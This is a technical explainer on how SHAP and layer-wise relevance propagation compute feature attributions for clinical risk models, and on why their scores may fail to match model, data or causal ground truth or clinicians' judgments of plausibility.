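# Validating SHAP and LRP feature attributions: tests against known ground truth and the limits of agreement with clinicians

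## What would make a feature attribution correct?

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Two well-known techniques are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a neural network's output backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. Medical researchers use these scores to find out which facts about a patient contributed to a predicted risk.

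The models are built by supervised learning. Developers collect past cases, each with a set of features (input variables such as age or a laboratory value) and a known outcome to predict, such as death in hospital. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs fit the recorded outcomes reasonably well. The model can then estimate a new patient's risk from their features. If the model is a short formula, anyone can see how it uses each feature. Researchers cannot read a neural network or an ensemble of several hundred decision trees this way, so they apply attribution methods post-hoc, meaning after training and without changing the model.

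### One patient and her scores

An invented patient, a woman of 74, is at the end of her first day in intensive care. Her lactate, a blood value that rises when tissues run short of oxygen, is 4.2 mmol/L, about twice the upper limit of normal. Her mean blood pressure is low at 61 mmHg. A treatment code in her record shows that the team has started norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure. The hospital's model estimates her risk of dying in the unit at 42%, compared with an average of 12% for all its patients. An attribution method might divide the 30-point gap into 13 points for lactate, 9 for the treatment code, 5 for blood pressure and 3 for age.

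Those four numbers are local attributions, so they apply only to her, and the next patient will get different ones. A global attribution gives each feature one score for the whole model, and researchers often calculate it by averaging the size of the local scores over many patients. *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) has both kinds. Its global ranking puts low bicarbonate, ventilator use and pulmonary artery pressure at the top. In its local example, high pulmonary artery pressure, dependence on a ventilator the day after surgery, and lactate contribute most to one patient's predicted 94.4% chance of death.

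Clinical papers tend to present a ranking like this and remark that it fits what doctors know. Cheng, Ye and Wei (2026), in *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, predicted hospital deaths in neurological intensive care from the records of 6,842 patients. Their SHAP ranking puts level of consciousness first, then mechanical ventilation, age, lactate, an organ-failure score, drugs that raise blood pressure, and creatinine. Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, did a similar analysis for 20,058 patients with an irregular heart rhythm and described their top features as "clinically plausible predictors". *Interpretable Adaptive Graph Fusion Network for Mortality and Complication Prediction in ICUs* reports that its top features "align with established critical care knowledge" and counts this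 as validation that strengthens the model's credibility.

In *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026) advise developers to check that attributions are clinically coherent, and to reconsider a model if implausible features dominate without a justification. They also warn that SHAP scores are not evidence of causal effects, and Cheng and colleagues give a similar warning about the treatment variables in their own model. So agreement with medical knowledge counts in a model's favour, but the listed features should not be read as causes. It is much less clear what that agreement is evidence of.

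### What "true driver" can mean

Judging whether a feature attribution is correct requires a correct answer to compare it with, usually called ground truth. There are three candidates for that ground truth.

Model ground truth is the set of features on which the trained model's output depends. Age is outside this set if changing the age given to the model, with everything else fixed, never changes the predicted risk for any patient. Associational ground truth is the set of features that are statistically related to the outcome in the data. This set does not depend on the model. Causal ground truth is the set of features that would change the outcome if someone changed them in the patient. In the notation of causal inference, a feature X is outside the causal set if P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution of the outcome Y when someone sets X to x, is the same for every x.

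Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, work through these notions and some finer ones, each time by defining exactly what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. They treat them as "different scientific questions rather than competing estimates of a single underlying quantity". The invented patient shows how far the answers can part. Because she is invented, the facts about her hospital can simply be laid down:

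| Feature | Score (points of risk) | Does the model's output depend on it? | Is it related to death in the data? | Would changing it in the patient change her risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | +13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treatment code | +9 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the drug lowers the risk |
| Blood pressure | +5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | +3 | Yes | No | No |

Lactate is a by-product of her failing circulation, so filtering it out of her blood would not improve her circulation. The treatment code is associated with death because doctors give norepinephrine to the sickest patients, although the drug itself helps them. The code's score of +9 correctly describes both the model and the data, but stopping the drug because of that score would do harm.

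Age is the unusual one because it is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the outcome that helps prediction by removing noise from another feature. In this hospital, patients die at the same rate at every age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so the model needs her age to judge how low 61 mmHg is for her. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. In real intensive care units, death rates do vary with age. In the development data of Cheng and colleagues, the patients who died were on average almost eight years older than the survivors.

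The opposite mismatch is also possible, where an attribution credits a feature that the model doesn't use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, predicted death within five years for 25,535 participants in an American health survey. Their linear model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and deliberately left out body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero. Another gave it some credit because it is correlated with the features that the model does use. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different purposes. Scores should be true to the model when a person who has been refused a loan wants to know why the bank's model produced that result. A biologist looking for genes that matter in leukaemia isn't interested in one particular model and needs scores that are true to the data.

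Haufe and colleagues make the same point by comparing what different users need. A developer who wants to drop unused inputs needs the model ground truth. A physician worried about features with no biological relevance needs to know how those features relate to the outcome. A regulator looking at a hiring model needs to know whether it uses the applicant's sex and, if so, why. Haufe and colleagues see no current method that serves all of these purposes.

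"Causal" can refer to the effect of changing the model's inputs or of changing the patient. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues that attribution is a causal problem, but the intervention is on the model's inputs. Overwriting the patient's lactate of 4.2 with 1.0 will lower her predicted risk without changing her condition. Basu (2020), in *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, gives a similar example from lung cancer. Chest pain is a result of the cancer, not a cause, yet a model may well use it to predict the disease. A high score for chest pain would then describe the model correctly, even though treating the pain would not treat the tumour.

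### From score to model to data to cause

A reader who concludes that lactate causes death because it has the highest attribution score has made three inferences, each of which can fail independently: from the score to the model, from the model to the data, and from the data to a cause.

How a score relates to the model depends heavily on conventions that users rarely see, such as what it means for a feature to be "absent". The credit given to body mass index is one result of these conventions. A feature the model uses can also score zero, because, as Raskutti and colleagues point out, positive and negative contributions can cancel. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of those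 methods may have been measuring different things, in which case their disagreement doesn't prove that any of them was wrong. But a clinical paper that shows only one method's output gives readers one of several possible rankings.

The model uses the patient's age although age has no relation to death in that hospital, so we can't infer from a feature's use in the model that it is associated with the outcome. Haufe and colleagues consider a method that highlights such features unsuitable for most of its intended uses, and want methods to give a significant score only to features statistically associated with the outcome. Duplicate information causes a different problem. Suppose a record holds two identical blood-pressure readings, one from a cuff and one from an arterial line. One model may average the two and another may use only the cuff, and both will predict equally well. Their model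 ground truths differ although the data are the same, and neither reading adds anything once the other is known. Statisticians therefore distinguish a feature's association with the outcome taken alone from its association given the other features, and the software package *xplainfi* (2026) organises its importance measures around this distinction. The data-based answer can depend on which kind of association is meant.

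A model may also have learned very little. Nguyen and Mittal trained a second model to predict how long patients would stay in intensive care. On an older database from the same hospital, it explained 3.8% of the variance, and they concluded that first-day data hold too little signal to predict length of stay. Their SHAP analysis still identified predictors of a prolonged stay that they describe as clinically plausible. Those scores could describe the model perfectly yet explain very little about why patients stay longer.

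Statisticians have warned longest about the step from data to cause. A confounder, meaning a common cause of a feature and the outcome, can make the two correlate even if neither affects the other. Treatments are especially prone to confounding because doctors choose them according to how ill the patient is. In *A machine learning model for predicting short-term in-hospital mortality* (2026), which covers heart-attack patients with chronic lung disease, beta-blockers top the SHAP ranking, and patients who did not receive them get a higher predicted risk. The ranking would look the same whether the drugs protect patients or doctors withheld them from those whose circulation was too weak to tolerate them. *Improving mortality prediction in critically ill cancer patients* (2026) ranks "therapeutic objectives" second, after ventilatory support, among its predictors of death in intensive care,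 and the aims of treatment presumably reflect how the doctors already rated the patient's chances. Cheng and colleagues describe how this can become circular. Some deaths follow a decision to withdraw life support, which doctors base partly on age and depressed consciousness, so a model trained on such deaths may learn past practice along with biology.

Predictive attributions can also miss causes. If an infection kills only by lowering blood pressure, the infection is a cause of death, but it adds nothing to prediction once the model has the blood pressure. Raskutti and colleagues use this structure (a cause, a mediator, an outcome) to show that a feature can matter causally and be statistically redundant. They also prove that if someone assigns a feature's values at random, as in a drug trial, the feature is unrelated to the outcome exactly when it has no causal effect on it, but nobody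 can assign age at random. One recent method, *FADO* (2026), is meant to estimate from tabular data what an intervention on each feature would do, and its rankings are qualitatively different from those of ordinary predictive attributions.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the confusion about clinical approval comes from mixing up two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. A feature attribution is faithful to the extent that its scores reflect what the model computes, so faithfulness is judged against the model ground truth. Plausibility is judged against what people already expect or believe.

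A clinician's approval tests plausibility, because she compares the scores with her medical knowledge and does not inspect the computation inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness, they would not need the explanation. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction in its online catalogue of evaluation methods. Ground truth that follows from how the data were generated can test fidelity, the catalogue's word for faithfulness, while ground truth from human annotation tests plausibility.

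A clinician would probably accept all four scores for the 74-year-old woman, because she is old, her lactate is high, her blood pressure is low and she is on norepinephrine. The clinician would accept the score for age even though age has nothing to do with death in that hospital, and would accept it just as easily if the model ignored age and the attribution method had produced the 3 points by mistake.

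Clinicians' disapproval of an attribution is also hard to interpret. In *Optimizing In-Hospital Mortality Prediction After Cardiac Surgery*, most features behaved as clinicians would expect, but blood acidity and level of consciousness did not. The model may have learned something false about these two features, or SHAP may have misdescribed a sensible model. Haufe and colleagues also note, in general terms, that a model could pick up a real pattern that no clinician knows about, in which case an expert might reject a correct explanation.

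Faithfulness is hard to test directly because nobody can find the correct attribution by inspecting a trained network. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes current tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by building the data or the model themselves, so that they know the true drivers. Do SHAP and LRP scores then recover those drivers? And when clinicians find such scores sensible, what does that show beyond a match with clinical belief?

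## How does SHAP compute its scores?

SHAP scores are estimates of Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the idea to predictions, treating the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017. The exact calculation adds a patient's features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added.

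As a formula, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all n features. The sum runs over every coalition S, meaning any group of features that excludes i. The value function v represents the model's output when only the features in a given coalition are known, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which the members of S come before i and the remaining features come after it. With four features, as for the invented 74-year-old patient, there are 24 orderings, and each feature can be added to eight coalitions.

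### What the axioms guarantee

Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the difference between the full prediction and the starting value, as the patient's 13, 9, 5 and 3 points add up to the gap between 42% and 12%. Symmetry means that two features get the same score if they make the same change to every coalition. The null player axiom means that a feature scores zero if it never changes the value of any coalition. Additivity means that if v is the sum of two value functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two functions. Software can therefore score each tree in an ensemble separately and add up the results.

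These conditions are weaker than they look. Efficiency fixes only the total, so a wrong division of the 30 points would also satisfy it. The null-player axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the value function v, but a feature that does change v can also score zero if its contributions cancel. Most importantly, the axioms apply to v rather than to the model itself. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* shows that, as a result, two features the model treats identically can get different scores. Suppose a model adds 10 points of risk for norepinephrine and 10 points for dialysis, and the two treatments are independent. If 90% of patients get norepinephrine and 20% get dialysis, a patient on both scores 1 point for norepinephrine and 8 for dialysis. Sundararajan and Najmi had presented a similar case as a failure of symmetry. *Feature relevance quantification* defends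 the result as sensible, because the rarer value does more to explain why this patient differs from the average. A low SHAP score may therefore mean only that most patients share the feature.

### Filling in the missing features

A model that expects a lactate value can't run without one, so v(S) needs a rule for the features outside S. There are two main rules. The marginal value function, which many papers call interventional, keeps the patient's own values for S and takes the rest from randomly chosen other patients:

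v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function, also called observational, averages only over patients who match her on S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The two agree when the features are independent, but they can differ otherwise. For example, suppose a model outputs its first input, f = x₁, and ignores x₂. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), their correlation is 0.8, and the patient has x₁ = x₂ = 1. If we know only that x₂ is 1, the expected value of x₁ is 0.8.

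| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two features there are two orders, so each score is the average of two changes. Under the marginal rule, x₁ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and x₂ adds nothing, so the scores are (1, 0). Under the conditional rule, x₁ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes second, which averages to 0.6. Feature x₂ adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores approach an even split, even though the model never uses x₂.

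Both pairs of scores satisfy all four axioms. Although f does not depend on x₂, the feature is not a null player in the conditional game, because knowing its value changes the output we expect.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think the marginal scores are the right ones because attribution concerns changes to the model's inputs, not to the patient. Entering a different number for x₂ has no effect on the number entered for x₁, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary distribution, as they do under the marginal rule. This argument requires no knowledge of how the characteristics affect one another in the patient. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule and used the marginal rule as an approximation because it was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider that definition mistaken, and they wrote partly to stop others from trying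 to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional values better.

The main objection to the marginal rule is that mixing values from different patients can create impossible patients. The rule may combine a systolic blood pressure of 80 from one patient with a diastolic pressure of 95 from another, and the model's output for such a person could be almost anything, since no training case resembled them. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland favoured the conditional rule for this reason in risk management. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also argues that the marginal rule's main advantage, that it guarantees a score of zero for features the model doesn't use, matters little in practice because most models use every feature to some degree.

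Chen and colleagues, who named the dispute and defend both rules, also tested them. For the model's side, they trained a logistic regression on loans from a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further when they ranked features by marginal scores. This was nearly inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly how much the prediction changes when the feature is set to its mean.

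To test SHAP as a way to learn about the data, Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did at every position in the ranking, because they passed credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. Changing the model gave a similar benefit. Marginal scores ranked the genes better with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, and fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even a scientist who cares only about the data has an alternative to conditional SHAP. Spreading credit also has a drawback, because some of it goes to genes with no effect.

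In a clinical paper, the marginal rule is suited to explaining how the hospital's model reached 42%, and the conditional rule to identifying which facts about a patient carry information about that prediction. Causal versions of SHAP use another value function, based on assumptions about how the features affect one another.

### How the software estimates the scores

Exact calculation requires a value for every coalition of features. A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, over a million for 20 features, and each value is an average over many patients. The SHAP software therefore offers several shortcuts. Most need background data, a set of reference patients used to define the "average" prediction and fill in values for missing features.

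| Method | Models | What it calculates | Where background data enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | Any | An estimate of the marginal scores from a sample of coalitions | As values for missing features |
| TreeSHAP, interventional mode | Tree ensembles | The exact marginal scores for the chosen background | As values for missing features |
| TreeSHAP, path-dependent mode | Tree ensembles | A rough version of the conditional scores | Only as counts of training cases stored in the trees |
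| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | An approximation to the marginal scores | As reference patients for comparison |
| Gradient SHAP | Models with gradients | Averaged gradients, which can differ from Shapley values | As starting points |

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It samples coalitions, estimates v for each, and fits one number per feature so that the numbers in each coalition add up as closely as possible to that coalition's value. Very small and very large coalitions get the most weight. If the regression includes every coalition and uses the right weights, the solution is exactly the Shapley values.

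TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute scores without sampling coalitions. In interventional mode, it compares the patient with each background case. In path-dependent mode, when a tree splits on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training cases that went each way. This captures only some of the correlation between features. If a tree splits only on x₁, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives x₂ a score of zero, whereas the exact conditional score in the worked example is 0.4. Users who supply no background data get path-dependent mode, often without realizing they have made a choice.

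DeepSHAP runs the data of the patient and a reference patient through a neural network and passes the difference between the two outputs backwards, layer by layer, much as LRP does. It repeats this for each reference patient and averages the results. The rules for single layers are simple, but chaining them does not generally produce the Shapley values of the whole network. Gradient SHAP picks a random point on the straight line between a reference patient and the actual patient, measures how steeply the output changes with each feature there, and multiplies that slope by the difference between the two patients' values for the feature. It averages the results over many points and reference patients.

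The choice of background data can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a linear model adds half a point of risk per year of age. For a 74-year-old, age scores +3 if the background patients average 68 years and −2 if they average 78. Both scores are correct, but readers can't interpret either one unless the paper describes its background data.

### Estimation error is only part of the problem

The distance between an estimate and the exact Shapley value is estimation error, and more computing reduces it. If the software draws M coalitions independently according to the Shapley weights, and the contributions of a feature all lie between a and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no more than

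(b − a) × √( ln(2/δ) / 2M )

If a feature's contributions span 40 points of risk, an estimate from 1,000 sampled coalitions is within about 1.7 points of the exact value with 95% probability. Sampling four times as many coalitions halves that margin. *Corr-SHAP* (El Hamdi, Charaabi and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for a method that samples some coalitions more often than others and uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

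The scores of 0 and 0.4 for x₂ are exact answers to different questions, so more sampling can't settle which one to use. El Hamdi and colleagues say that KernelSHAP's assumption of independent features biases its scores. That is true if the conditional scores are the target, but Janzing and colleagues hold that KernelSHAP already has the right target. *Corr-SHAP* also counts close agreement with KernelSHAP as a success, which is an odd test for a method meant to remove KernelSHAP's bias.

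Gradient SHAP has a similar limitation. For the model f = x₁²x₂, with a single reference patient at (0, 0) and a patient at (1, 1), the Shapley values are ½ and ½, since neither feature changes the output without the other. The averaged gradients converge to ⅔ and ⅓ instead, so taking more samples does not correct the error.

### What the scores cannot reveal about small changes

Even if the software calculates the marginal scores exactly, using them to infer whether the predicted risk would fall if a patient's lactate were a little lower can be no better than guessing, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024). Many users would make this inference from a lactate score of +13.

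A SHAP score does not determine how a model's prediction changes near a patient's feature values. Suppose lactate is a model's only feature, and the model predicts a risk of 42% for this patient and 12% on average. SHAP scores must add up to the difference between these two predictions, a property called efficiency, so lactate's score is 30 points. The score is the same whether the risk curve is rising, flat or falling at her lactate value of 4.2, as long as the average stays at 12%. The argument for models with more features is longer but similar. For any behaviour of the model near the patient and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both by changing its output for patients unlike her.

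The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (the same property as efficiency) and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Marginal SHAP satisfies both conditions. Conditional SHAP breaks linearity when features are correlated, as the 0.4 for an unused feature shows, but it does not help with the lactate model, where it gives the same scores as marginal SHAP. The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously around the patient's value, with some background data outside the small range of interest. Finally, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

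Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the score to tell two behaviours apart, such as rising and falling risk, has a specificity of at most 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than a coin toss. If a rule correctly classifies at least 80% of the models in one group, then in the worst case it correctly classifies no more than 20% of those in the other.

This is a worst-case result, and SHAP might do better on models trained on real patients than on the constructed ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the problem is wider. For a simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, they prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the local effect at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets of tables and images, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.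 SHAP scores were close to useless for predicting whether the output would rise or fall, or whether it would change at all. Plain gradients and LIME, which fits a simple model around one patient, could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to chance on images.

The theorem rules out a common use of SHAP scores, though it doesn't make SHAP wrong as a division of the gap between 42% and 12%. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results. That conclusion does not follow. By their advice, someone who wants to know what the model predicts at a lactate of 3.2 should run it again with that value.

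Equally accurate models can rank strongly correlated features in different orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, concludes from this that no single ranking of all the features can be both faithful to each model and stable from one model to the next. A hospital that retrains its model may therefore get a new list of top features even if its patients haven't changed.

### Irrelevant features with the highest scores

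Huang and Marques-Silva make a more fundamental criticism in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), claiming that exact Shapley values can rank features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) work through a decision tree with four features, each either 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise.

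For an input of four zeros, the output is 0. Changing feature 1 alone leaves the output at 0, while changing any one of the other three features turns it to 1. Yet feature 1, which is irrelevant here, has the largest Shapley value in absolute size, at 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. Because the four features are independent in this example, the marginal and conditional rules both produce these scores.

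This happens because of the coalitions. When no feature values are known, the average output is 3/16. Knowing that feature 1 is zero raises it to 3/8. The Shapley value includes this change even though it does not matter for this input, given the actual values of the other features.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for at least one of the function's 16 inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the highest score for at least one input. Counted by input instead of by function, their totals work out to about 10% and 0.16%. These counterexamples prove that SHAP can score an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, but they can't show how common this is in practice, because the set of all possible functions isn't a sample of the models that hospitals use.

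Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature "irrelevant" to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. Feature 1 is irrelevant in this sense for the input of four zeros, but the tree uses it for other inputs, so it belongs to the model ground truth as defined in the first section. Its score is correct as part of an account of how the output came to differ from the average, but misleading as a guide to which feature values settled this particular prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed", but the example supports a narrower conclusion, that they are unsuitable for finding the features on which one prediction depends.

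The reverse error is also possible. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) gives a two-feature example in which the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on x₂. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output, but it scores 0 because its contributions of +0.25 and −0.25 cancel. Feature x₂ scores 0.25, although changing it would have no effect while x₁ stays at 1.

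### Repaired value functions

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute all of these failures to the value function, and they consider the marginal rule inadequate too. They would keep Shapley values but use value functions based on whether the model's output stays the same as it was for the patient, or close enough to it, when the missing features vary. Marques-Silva and colleagues followed this in 2025 with a new version, nuSHAP, and an algorithm for estimating it.

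A simple rule of this kind gives a coalition the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they do not. In the four-feature tree, only coalitions containing all of features 2, 3 and 4 would have the value 1, so those three features would score ⅓ each and feature 1 would score zero. But these scores do not divide up the difference between the prediction and the average, so they could not replace the 13, 9, 5 and 3 points in the patient's explanation.

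In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) respond to the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified. They replace the background population with small random changes around the patient's own values, so the model's behavior for very different patients has little influence on the scores. They define v(S) as the variance of the output when the features in S stay fixed and the others fluctuate. A feature is important if fixing it greatly reduces this variance. They report better results than KernelSHAP and LIME on synthetic and real data. But because variance has no direction, a feature that raises the risk in a linear model and one that lowers it equally fast get the same score if both fluctuate by the same amount. A doctor could therefore learn that the prediction is sensitive to lactate without learning whether higher lactate raises or lowers the predicted risk.

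## How does LRP compute its scores?

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from a neural network's output to its inputs. It never removes features, so it needs no rule for missing ones. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to measure how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's decision.

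### The backward pass

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. If neuron j receives inputs xᵢ with weights wᵢⱼ and has bias bⱼ, its sum is zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. The common ReLU neuron outputs zⱼ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

LRP starts with an ordinary prediction and stores the value of every neuron. It then gives the output neuron a relevance equal to the network's score. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that in a classifier, this is the score before softmax, the step that turns raw scores into probabilities. LRP divides the output neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, according to how much each contributed to its sum. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the patient's features. A neuron that fed several others receives a share from each, and LRP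 adds these shares to get its relevance.

If no relevance leaks away, every layer has the same total:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = the sum of the features' scores

This property is called conservation. It is LRP's counterpart to efficiency in SHAP, and it is just as weak a guarantee. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) points out that a method could satisfy it by spreading the score evenly over all pixels, or by giving everything to the first pixel. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on the rule for dividing each neuron's relevance.

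### Four rules and one neuron

The simplest rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ ] Rⱼ

The scores explode when zⱼ is close to zero. If two contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, a relevance of 1 turns into scores of 30 and −29. LRP-ε therefore moves the denominator away from zero by a small constant:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) ] Rⱼ

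LRP-γ increases the influence of positive weights, where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ xᵢ(wᵢⱼ + γwᵢⱼ⁺) / Σₖ xₖ(wₖⱼ + γwₖⱼ⁺) ] Rⱼ

LRP-αβ divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with α − β = 1 so that the total stays the same:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ α(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁺ − β(xᵢwᵢⱼ)⁻ / Σₖ(xₖwₖⱼ)⁻ ] Rⱼ

Consider one neuron with inputs 1 and 1, weights 3 and −1, no bias, and a relevance of 2.

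| Rule | Where developers commonly use it | Input 1 | Input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Last layers, near the output | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | Near the output | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | Middle layers, sometimes down to the input | 2.4 | −0.4 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | Convolutional layers, which detect local patterns | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | Convolutional layers | 4 | −2 | 2 |

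Although the neuron and its inputs are the same in every row, the second input counts strongly against the outcome under one rule and not at all under another. A clinician who sees no negative score for a feature can't tell whether the feature gave the network no evidence against the outcome or the rule discarded that evidence.

The ε rule loses 0.4 of the relevance in this example, and the loss grows with ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) uses an ε of 0.001, while *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, uses 1. In the example neuron, an ε of 0.001 would lose almost no relevance, and an ε of 1 would lose a third of it. Biases also absorb relevance because zⱼ includes them, as the formulas in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*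 (2023) show. With a bias of 2, the neuron's sum would be 4, and LRP-0 would assign half of the neuron's relevance to the bias instead of the inputs.

Most users combine several rules. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle, and zᴮ, a rule for values with fixed limits such as pixels, near the input. Such combinations are chosen partly to make the resulting map readable. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) recommends LRP-γ for the lower layers so that the map is smooth enough for people to interpret. It also criticizes the need to adjust the constants, or the mixture of rules, for each dataset. Sarpong and Commey report that such mixtures are empirically more faithful to the model than any single rule.

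These recommendations come mostly from work on images. Patient data differ because developers usually standardise features, so a below-average blood pressure enters the network as a negative number. The simple LRP-γ formula is designed for positive inputs. It is meant to amplify contributions that raise a neuron's sum, but when a negative input is multiplied by a positive weight, it amplifies a contribution that lowers the sum. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (2024) gives a longer version of the formula that handles negative inputs correctly.

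### Gradient times input

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 reduces to something much simpler. An active neuron passes on exactly its sum zⱼ, so the zⱼ in the denominator of one layer cancels the same number in the numerator of the layer above. Only the weights along the active paths remain, and their combined effect is the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each feature:

Rᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

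*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites three earlier proofs of this result for networks of linear layers, ReLU neurons and max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values. LRP-0 therefore has the gradient's main defect, which is that in deep networks it can vary erratically between almost identical inputs. The other rules are meant to give smoother scores.

The formula also makes the scores depend on how developers code the data. A feature with the value zero gets a score of zero under all four rules, because each share is proportional to xᵢ. A patient of average age therefore gets no relevance for age if the developers standardise it, but probably gets some if they enter it in years, even if the two networks make identical predictions.

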